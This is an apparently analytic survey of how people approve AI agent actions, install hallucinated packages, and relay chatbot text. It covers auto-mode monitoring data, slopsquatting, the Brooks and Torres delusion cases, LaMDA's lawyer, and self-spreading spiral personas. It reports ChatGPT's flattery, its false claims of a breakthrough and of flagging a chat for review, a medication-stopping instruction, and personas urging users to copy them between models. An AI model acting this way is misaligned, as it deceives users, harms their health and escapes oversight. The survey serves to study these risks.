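Users are far more critical of plans. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these, which Anthropic interprets as closer scrutiny. This may be partly because plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show users when they ask for approval, and finds that plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. The usual prompt for a single command shows one raw line, which people without technical training typically can't judge. Even an expert may learn little from it, because a command like "python3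 setup.py" runs whatever the file contains.

A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single step, independently of the others, and rejects a plan if they object to at least one step. They would reject a plan of 16 steps with probability

$$1-0.97^{16}\approx 39\%.$$

The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore arise even if people examined each step of a plan no more closely than a single command. This is only a possibility, because real plans vary in length and people's objections are not independent. Many rejections of plans are probably corrections of the approach and have little to do with danger. Approving a sound plan also doesn't protect the user from a bad command later. For instance, a plan to install the missing software may not name the software.

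### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic measured something close to $a_d$ in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers believed they were in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving it did no harm.

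The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model checks the agent's actions instead of the user, and this automated check blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
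| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review every command after the software check would have added very little. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and software to catch.

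Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is barely above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject, roughly what one would expect if testers had stopped reading. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but some of it may reflect who was still being tested at that point, because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. This applies unless Anthropic chose at random when to swap in the dangerous commands, which it doesn't mention doing.

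The 13.6% may not hold for ordinary users. The testers were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Participants in the hidden-agenda test with Gemma 2 may have trusted their study in the same way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But people who know that someone is evaluating them usually take more care, which would make the true rate lower than 13.6%.

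Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and promoted the change in the same article as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. The article reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped in the experiment but not how many harmless ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

An independent experiment found people much more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action stopped 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the rest. Their overall approval rate was about

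$$\frac{11\times 0.941+7\times 0.404}{18}\approx 73\%.$$

The conditions of Yan's study may partly explain the difference from 13.6%. Participants only had to review, and they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands. They saw 18 prompts rather than dozens or hundreds, and more than a third of these deserved a refusal. People seem able to refuse many unwanted actions when these are common and easy to understand, but with coding agents they are mostly rare and hard to understand.

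Even so, 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to call, while only 35% let it read private messages. Similarly, people in the field studies complied more readily with requests that seemed to have a sensible purpose.

### Leaving approval to software

Yan's participants made little use of the chance to decide in advance, which is one remedy for approval fatigue. A second group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They stopped about 40% of all unwanted actions, fewer than the group without rules.

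Anthropic's remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, the harness allows routine actions, such as reading files and editing the project, and sends the rest to a checking model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which a person at a permission prompt may read, so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision.

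The check also makes mistakes. In tests that Anthropic published in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so careful people do catch some of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

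Records from real sessions also favour the check, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

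A shared check can also fail for everyone at once, because the same model makes every decision. If a dangerous command gets past the check for one of 100 users, it may get past it for all of them. If each user instead had an independent 5% chance of stopping the command, the chance that all 100 would approve it would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so somebody would almost certainly notice it and might report it. The shared check would still prevent far more harm in most cases, because stopping the command on one computer doesn't protect the 95 or so people who have already run it.

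### Package names that models invent

A text-only chatbot has no harness and therefore no permission prompt. The user approves a command by copying it, and the chatbot's provider usually can't see whether they ran it. However, language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and this kind of error leaves traces elsewhere. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If someone registers an invented package name, they can count how many people and programs try to install it.

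Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They gave 16 models programming tasks, collected 576,000 code samples, and checked the packages the code required against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for nonexistent packages. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

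An ordinary user would not have seen all of these names. Only about 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. This imitates a user who asks for help after an error.

The errors were often repeatable. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times, 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns. An attacker can therefore collect such names by asking ordinary questions, register one with malicious code inside, and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

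Newer commercial models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. At least one invented name appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of answers. If the rate is 3% per answer and errors are independent, someone who asks 50 programming questions has a 78% chance of seeing at least one invented name. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach customers of several companies. Small open models, which people can run on their own computers, do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), models from three open families had average rates between 18% and 48%.

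Models can also make an invented package look trustworthy. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a test in which a user with a deadline asked for help with a package that does not exist. Of the 17 models tested, 16 treated the package as real, and one supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. In another case, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which removes a reader's main reason to check it.

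### Whether people install what a model names

An install command fails if no one has registered the package name. Once someone has, the result depends on the tool. One such tool, npx, downloads and runs npm packages. In *npx Confusion*, the security researcher Eriksen describes how it shows the package name and asks "Ok to proceed?" without indicating whether the package is safe. He admits he would have pressed "y" without thinking.

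The best-known test is Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Models had repeatedly generated instructions for users to install a nonexistent Python package called "huggingface-cli", so Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. He counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months, after using a second dummy package to estimate how many came from automated scanners. The documentation of a research project at Alibaba even included the instruction to install it.

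It is hard to say how many of these downloads were due to AI. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news article that gives a lower count of more than 15,000, notes that they may also have come from mistaken advice on forums or from users' own errors. People could easily get the name wrong without a chatbot, because a real tool called huggingface-cli exists but is installed with a different command. The download count also doesn't show how many people installed the package, since an automated system may download it every time it rebuilds a program.

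A later case has a clearer origin but far smaller numbers. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model apparently merged the names of two real packages into "react-codeshift". The name appeared in AI-written instructions for coding agents that somebody published in October 2025, seemingly without review. People copied these instructions into 237 public code repositories. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026. After an initial burst from scanners, the package had one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the instructions, so it is unclear how often, if ever, a person approved the download.

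Criminals have been slow to exploit invented package names. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months, and only one registration is known to have contained malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously removed malicious packages. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, a Czech news report, counts PhantomRaven, a campaign revealed in October 2025, among the first large attacks in which researchers recognised slopsquatting.

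As with the ClickFix pages, the data don't include how many people saw an invented name and did not act on it. The downloads show that people, or agents working for them, sometimes run code from a package that nobody has checked. They provide little evidence of how easily a model could exploit this for its own purposes. A text-only model can recommend a package name but can't register it, so whoever registers it decides what code the user runs.

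## Logs and case reports of people passing on a chatbot's words

Nobody counts how often people copy a chatbot's text into an email or read it out to a friend. The chatbot's provider has the text, but learns that a user passed it on only if the user later mentions it to the chatbot. A study of Claude conversations found some remarks of this kind. News outlets have also reported on a few people who said they contacted lawyers, government agencies or journalists because a chatbot had suggested it.

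### Drafted messages in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models did most of the reading. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour in them. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using typical phrases instead of real quotations.

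The researchers studied disempowerment, which they defined as coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. For example, a user who lets Claude decide what to write to an estranged parent could end up acting against their own values. The researchers counted an outcome as having happened only if the user gave some sign of it, such as regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

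In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many users said explicitly that they had sent the text, and they often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked or rejected them, and some conflicts worsened.

Such cases were rare. Signs of actual distorted action of any kind appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. Severe potential for each of the three outcomes appeared in less than one conversation in a thousand, and the most common, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076%. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. By the same arithmetic, 0.018% would be 18,000.

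In a much larger group of conversations, people handed over their side of a correspondence with no sign of regret. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations, a little under 1% of the sample, with a moderate or severe potential for distorted action. Most often, Claude had written a complete script, and the most common subject was a personal relationship. In some, Claude supplied romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including the emojis and what time to send them. Users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes and then came back to ask how to reply.

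None of these figures measures how often people relay a chatbot's words. They leave out someone who sends a landlord an email the chatbot drafted and is happy with it, and most relaying is presumably like that. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. But errors by the rating model could make them too high. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If it wrongly found signs of distorted action in one conversation out of 10,000, those errors would account for 150 of the 270.

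In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential of this kind received more approval than average. Conversations with actual distorted action received much less approval, but this is almost true by definition, since regret was one of the signs used to identify them. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of those who had acted on such beliefs seemed to keep believing them.

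A company that relies on such ratings would learn that people enjoy receiving a script, but would hear about the consequences only from the few who return. This could lead developers to train models to write more scripts, though there is little sign of that so far. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, a scoring model of the kind used in training Claude neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

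Most of these cases are reliance, because the users had sought help with their messages. They knew what the messages said, what they were for, where they were going and that a chatbot had written them, so only the recipients could have been unwitting.

### Speaking a chatbot's words aloud

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, studied what such recipients notice when they meet the messenger in person. They used the term "echoborg" for a person who speaks a chatbot's words. The idea comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s told 11- and 12-year-old children what to say through a hidden earpiece while teachers interviewed them. None of the teachers seemed to notice that the words weren't the children's own.

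In the most relevant experiment, 41 people believed they were having a ten-minute conversation with another participant. A researcher in the next room typed what they said into one of three chatbots. For about half of the participants, the chatbot's reply appeared on a screen. For the others, the researcher read the reply into a microphone, and a trained graduate student sitting opposite the participant heard it through an earpiece and repeated it.

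| | Reply on a screen | Reply spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |
| Suspected acting or a script | 2 of 21 | 15 of 20 |
| How human-like the partner seemed (1–10) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| How comfortable they felt (1–10) | 5.5 | 3.4 |

People who met the student found the conversation as unnatural as those who read the replies, and they felt less comfortable. They noticed that something was wrong but blamed the speaker, and a few thought the study was about talking to people with a disability. In another experiment, Corti and Gillespie told participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to, though the words always came from a chatbot. When a person spoke the words, 22 of 28 participants guessed that the partner was pretending, compared with 11 of 30 who read them on a screen.

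The chatbots of 2015 often gave replies that made no sense, and the average pause before an answer was about four to six seconds. Current models write far more naturally, so a listener today would have less reason to suspect anything. Hardly anyone in Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment suspected an AI.

The experiments don't show how willing people are to speak a chatbot's words, because the speakers were trained for the job and knew what they were doing. Speaking somebody else's words is common. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) mentions television presenters who follow a teleprompter and politicians who use speechwriters, and points out that a prepared speech can't adapt to what the other person says. A user who goes back to a chatbot after every reply from a romantic interest can get words that do adapt, though more slowly than through an earpiece.

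### A lawyer for LaMDA

In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. According to the public radio station Michigan Public (2022), his job was to test LaMDA's answers for prejudice, and he continued the conversations out of personal interest.

*Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine disputed magazine coverage saying he had hired a lawyer for the chatbot LaMDA. He said that LaMDA asked him to find a lawyer, that he invited one to his house, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" after it and the lawyer had talked. Lemoine described himself as only the catalyst. By this account, he both relayed LaMDA's request and gave an outsider access to the system.

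The claim that LaMDA first suggested a lawyer rests on Lemoine's word. Google described the same events as Lemoine trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. Even a complete record might not settle the matter, since a long discussion of a chatbot's rights could easily lead to a request for a lawyer. The conversation published in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) is also imperfect evidence, because Lemoine and a colleague combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts, though none of LaMDA's answers.

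The lawyer achieved little. Lemoine said that the lawyer began to make filings, that Google then sent a letter demanding that he stop, and that he later backed off for fear of losing his licence. Google denied sending the letter. Fortune (2022) reports that Google's stated reasons for putting Lemoine on leave included trying to hire a lawyer, leaking confidential information, and talking to members of a congressional committee about the company's conduct. Google later fired him, according to Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient says*.

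### Allan Brooks's warnings

Allan Brooks's case has a full transcript. Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, describes the next 21 days and 300 hours of conversation. ChatGPT praised his remarks as a revolutionary kind of mathematics, then falsely told him that a simulation based on it had broken the encryption that protects global payments.

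ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people about the danger, drafted the messages, and recommended that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so people would take him seriously. Brooks wrote to computer security professionals and to government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. He also phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. One recipient, a mathematician at a US federal agency, replied and asked for proof.

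This was persuasion, because Brooks had no plan to alert the security services when he asked about pi. It was also manipulation, because the reason ChatGPT gave him was false. He knew what he was sending, to whom, and that a chatbot had written it, but he didn't know the discovery was worthless and couldn't check the mathematics himself.

Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. When nobody answered his warnings, ChatGPT told him the silence was a sign of how serious the findings were. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the silence still made him doubt, and he described the work to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it told him that the discovery wasn't real.

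Gemini probably did better because it was seeing the story for the first time. When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts of up to 20 messages from the middle of Brooks's conversation and asked each for the next reply, both confirmed his breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had. A second chatbot is therefore a useful check if the user describes the claim afresh, but may help little if they paste in the conversation that produced it. Asking the same chatbot again in the same session seems to help very little.

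The transcript also shows ChatGPT claiming to have passed on a message itself. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports an analysis by Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. After Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no means of doing. Adler found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature.

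This kind of false claim makes human help less likely, because a user who believes the chatbot has already filed a report has less reason to file one. Brooks wrote to OpenAI anyway. The first replies were formulaic, but a support agent eventually acknowledged a critical failure in the company's safeguards.

### Eugene Torres and the press

In the same month, Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, began discussing with ChatGPT whether the world is a computer simulation. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), he soon believed he had to escape a false universe. On ChatGPT's instructions, he stopped taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine, and cut himself off from friends and family.

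He lost trust in ChatGPT when he needed $20 to renew his subscription and none of the chatbot's suggestions for getting the money worked, including a script to recite to a co-worker. When he demanded the truth, ChatGPT replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people. It then proposed that he expose the deception by alerting OpenAI and the press, including the reporter who later wrote the article, and told him that only he could prevent further victims.

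Torres sent an urgent message to OpenAI's customer support and gave the newspaper a transcript of more than 2,000 pages. Customer support hadn't answered him by the time the newspaper's article appeared in June 2025. The article reached a large audience, but it was about the harm chatbots can do. By then, Torres had come to believe that ChatGPT was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

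The newspaper's technology reporters had received messages from quite a few other people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed a great secret to them and told them to make it public. ChatGPT had sent others to well-known experts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of the AI-box games.

The chatbots may have given these instructions because they fitted the story, which is a simpler explanation than that a model was trying to reach the outside world. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who keep adding to a scene. In a story about an earth-shattering discovery, a warning to the authorities naturally comes next. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that even the confession to Torres was more flattery, since it cast him as the one who could put things right. This explanation seems sufficient for Brooks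 and Torres, though the reason for the messages would have made no difference to the people who received them.

### How far the logs and the cases can be trusted

In all three cases, someone did what they understood a chatbot to have proposed, but the people they contacted did little or nothing, so the chatbot's influence went little further. The agencies ignored Brooks or asked for proof, OpenAI had not answered Torres, and LaMDA's lawyer withdrew. The drafted messages in the Claude logs had more effect because they were ordinary, and people don't ask for proof before doing something like blocking a former partner.

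But reporters hear mainly about strange messages. If a chatbot suggested reporting a real fault to a regulator, and the regulator fixed it, that would hardly be news. The published cases may therefore make recipients look more sceptical than they usually are. They also can't show how often people make such contacts. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab lacked better data, so they simulated more than 2,000 conversations from 18 publicly reported cases of chatbots worsening a person's mental health.

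OpenAI's estimate is far higher. According to Santa Clara University, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users send messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't cover whether they wrote to anyone. Still, it suggests the reported cases are a very small and unrepresentative selection.

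The Claude study has a representative sample, but its unit is the conversation, not the person. Suppose that the average user has 500 conversations a year. At a rate of 0.018%, they would have

$$500\times 0.00018=0.09$$

conversations a year with signs of actual distorted action. If these were spread as widely as possible, 9% of users would have one in the course of a year. If a few people had most of them, as seems more likely, the share would be far smaller. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it looked at each conversation in isolation.

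For the same reason, the software would have missed much of what matters in a case like Brooks's. It might have flagged his conversation as one in which a user acted on a false belief, but it could not have shown whether anyone answered his emails unless he mentioned it. A person's whole chat history would reveal more, including who first proposed a contact and what the user did after a refusal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies such episodes this way. Observers can also study some relaying without access to private chats, such as people's posts on behalf of AI personas and their campaigns to keep a model in service.

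## People carrying text between AI sessions and models

Allan Brooks emailed warnings to agencies, which could ignore them, but a chatbot answers whatever its user pastes in. Users can therefore easily take a chatbot's words to another AI session, and many already use more than one service. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks*. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months, and 52.9% at least three. The sample came mainly from technology forums and professional networks, so the share among all users is probably lower. The survey did not cover whether people had copied text from one service to another.

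A much smaller study, *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), did look at copying. Ten adults in their twenties kept a diary of their chatbot use for four days and were then interviewed. One participant brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and pasted it into Claude to improve the style. Another pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT, said it was Claude's view and asked for ChatGPT's, hoping to start a debate. A third pasted ChatGPT's output into Gemini to find supporting evidence, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT and asked whether it was correct. The cycling club's volunteer did much the same with the diagnosis of the website's fault.

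Four of the ten participants checked one model's answers with another in a similar way. This is reliance, since nobody had to persuade them to do it. The study shows how people carry text between models, but it can't be used to estimate how many people do so, because the researchers recruited people who already combined several models.

Carrying text between models takes effort. Participants who switched models mid-task had to explain their goals and constraints again, and four sometimes stayed with a familiar chatbot to avoid this. Pyo and colleagues suggest a portable "task card" that would hold the goals, constraints and earlier outputs to give to the next model. People could then carry more text with less work, though they would probably read less of it.

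### What a copied answer carries

People usually copy an answer for its content, but they also copy its framing, instructions and style. All of this enters the receiving model's context, along with whatever the user has typed. If an answer begins "Since the disk is full", the next model is likely to answer as if the disk is full. This is probably why a second chatbot was a useful check on Brooks's claims only when he described them afresh. Telling ChatGPT that an answer is Claude's opinion may help, because it presents the text as something to judge.

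Pasted text can also contain instructions, such as a closing request to save a summary or answer in a certain format. A model may follow these as if the user had written them. The style of the text can also affect the model's output, because a model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. A persona, meaning a character that a model plays consistently, consists largely of style, so a page written in that persona may be enough to make another model adopt it.

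A user who reads every word of an AI's answer before copying it may still pass on an influence they can't see. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which harmless conversations containing specially selected words shifted AI agents' preferences among animals.

### Spiral personas

In the best-known case of people carrying text for chatbots, users posted, copied and stored text on behalf of AI personas they believed they had "awakened" (Adele Lopez, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, 2025). Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She read them without AI assistance, in case an AI system distorted the results.

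Lopez calls the characters "spiral personas" because they write constantly about spirals, along with recursion, consciousness and a vaguely religious idea of AI unity. She found almost none before January 2025, a few early that year, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. She thinks an update on 27 March is a likelier cause of the rise than the memory feature of 10 April, which came slightly too late to explain it.

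A typical case went through several stages, though the order and timing varied:

1. The user reports that their chatbot has awakened or that an entity has emerged.
2. The user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a short preface of their own and a long manifesto by the chatbot. Their earlier interests disappear from the account, and the chatbot writes most of the later comments. Such pairs call themselves "dyads".
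3. The pair starts a project, such as a website, a new forum, a campaign for AI rights, or a collection of prompts for awakening other AIs.
4. In some cases, the user stops writing altogether and posts only the chatbot's text.

The prompts, known as seeds, are short texts that tend to call up a persona of this kind when someone pastes them into a new session. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, which people in these communities considered less prone to awakenings, and about half worked. Users also moved existing personas to Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude, often at the chatbot's suggestion, using longer files that describe a particular character.

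*Parasitic AI* (2026), a later article that Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI, adds that about 30% of cases reached the project stage, a high rate for something that takes weeks of effort. But Lopez found these people because they posted in public, so the figure leaves out everyone who awakened a persona and told nobody. She also doesn't report how many cases she counted, and no second reader checked her judgments.

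Lopez thinks most spiral personas harm their users, mainly by encouraging false beliefs. She also found harmless cases, and at least one where a persona seems to have prevented a suicide. Few users had a psychotic break. Heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism appeared to make a case more likely.

### Conversations between chatbots through their users

Once two such users met on Reddit, each could paste the other's comment into their own chatbot and post its reply. This allowed long exchanges between the chatbots, which mostly affirmed each other's self-awareness. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." The messages often began and ended with elaborate rows of symbols, which Lopez thinks served partly to show the user which part to copy.

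In one exchange, the chatbots' messages included a function for base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few other characters. From then on, the whole conversation was in base64. It had garbled passages and many more spelling mistakes, which suggests that the models wrote the base64 themselves instead of running a program. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were posting, which would make them unwitting channels. But anyone can decode base64 with a free online tool, and nobody asked these users whether they had.

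Lopez decoded the messages, which included a rule against lethal force and a schedule for spreading the personas' ideas on social media. They also included a first task for human recruits, which was to paste a seed-like text into several AI systems and report the results. There is no evidence that anybody carried out the plan.

Other messages consisted entirely of emojis and alchemical symbols. When Lopez asked several models to translate one, most of the translations were about freedom, reflection and community, but one was advice on protecting human creativity. Text that people can't read may therefore convey little to models either.

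GPT-4o's users also relayed its words to the company that made it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days after users protested. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the private messages asking for its return. Unlike Brooks's emails, these messages reached people with some influence over the decision. But many customers also complained in their own words, so it is unclear whether the model's drafts made any difference.

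### Who or what does the spreading

Lopez suggests that the persona may be an agent with its own aims. She attributes these aims to the character rather than the underlying model, because the character can move between models. In her view, it may want what it asks for in its texts, such as rights, company and some memory that lasts beyond a chat. But she thinks a deliberate plan is not the most likely explanation, and expects that the pattern mostly arose by accident and persists because it happens to spread, as a parasite can exploit its host without intending to.

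Her evidence for aims is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. Some accused others of stealing their ideas, which suggests the accusers hadn't copied those ideas themselves. This shows the themes had a common source, but that source could simply be GPT-4o. If thousands of people have long, personal conversations with the same model, it may well tell many of them similar stories without having any aims.

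TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* reports a result that supports this simpler explanation. Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ends in August 2024, months before the wave began, so it can't have learned the pattern from the posts of 2025. A reader of Lopez's post proposed that seeds may work like prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein could already take that shape.

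Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that a persona is only a symptom of a replicating pattern of text, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. The pattern can exist in both models and people. A pattern that gets people to share it will become more common than one that doesn't, whatever the persona or the user intends. So even a persona that sincerely asks for kindness could belong to a pattern that harms users, and its apparent suffering might help the pattern spread.

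In the most prominent reply to Lopez, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist argued that the people spreading these texts probably believe the texts' claim that a sentient being is in trouble and needs their help. If so, their behaviour is misguided altruism and isn't mysterious. nostalgebraist compared leaving out their beliefs to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that makes its hosts build large halls and read aloud in them. Another reader thought this was a very good way to describe a religion, since the claims that spread best will do so whether or not they are true. nostalgebraist answered that a theory of how texts spread has to explain why people choose to pass on one text and not another, and that this depends on what they believe and feel.

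Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity motivate many users, and added that the chatbot inflates their sense of importance. Other readers thought it was more likely to reinforce that sense than to create it. Lopez argued that the relationship could be parasitic even if users had good motives. She compared it to an ant controlled by a parasitic fungus, which might feel happy and want to share the feeling while the fungus was still harming it.

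Two accounts give some direct evidence of what users believe. In one chat history that Moore and colleagues studied, a user offered articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims to be emerging as a mind, but the chatbot dismissed them. The user came to believe that the chatbot was being tormented, and the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. A commenter on Lopez's post described spending months in an elated, mystical state while carrying transcripts from one model to another. To save space, the commenter had the AI condense itself into a short "personality sigil", which they used to call up the same persona in ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi.

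These people's beliefs seem to explain most of what they did. This is compatible with selection, since people will do more to help a text that persuades them a mind is suffering. Nothing observed so far requires the persona to have aims, though it may have them. If beliefs drive the copying, telling people how easily a model produces such a character should reduce it, whereas a persona with aims might look for another way to persuade them.

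The cases differ in whether the user already wanted to take that kind of step. Some people went looking for a persona, found a seed and wanted to show off the result. Others had shown no interest in AI rights or mysticism until the chatbot brought them up. For them, persuasion is the better description, or manipulation where the chatbot used false claims to keep them involved.

### Douglas's predictions in late 2026

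Douglas wanted to draw testable predictions from the parasite analogy. In biology, a parasite that depends on a long relationship with its host does better if it leaves the host fairly healthy, while one that spreads through the environment can do more damage and still spread. Douglas therefore expected personas in private, long-term relationships to become milder, and patterns that spread through public posts or training data to become more harmful. The clearest prediction, published in February 2026, was that distinct strains would appear, each suited to one route or audience. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if single personas kept using many routes at once, that would count against the analogy.

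Spiralism looks fairly uniform so far. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian news report of August 2026, describes chatbots from different companies using the same language and pursuing the same goal of promoting AI rights. The best hint of differentiation is in Pollak's *Spiralware*, a field guide written about a year after the first reports, which introduces the subject with an app that promises union with a divine intelligence. Apps would be a new way for Spiralism to spread, but somebody has to build and sell them, so this one could equally be a case of people copying a fashion.

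Douglas also predicted that useful behaviour, such as seeking continuity and spreading seeds, would persist, while decoration, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, would drift. Both have persisted. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), also from August, finds that imagery in these communities has converged, with the spiral at the centre. Douglas had allowed that the spiral might turn out to be useful because it is associated with growth and recursion. That may be right, but the analogy then fits whether the symbols drift or stay the same, so it predicts less than it seems to.

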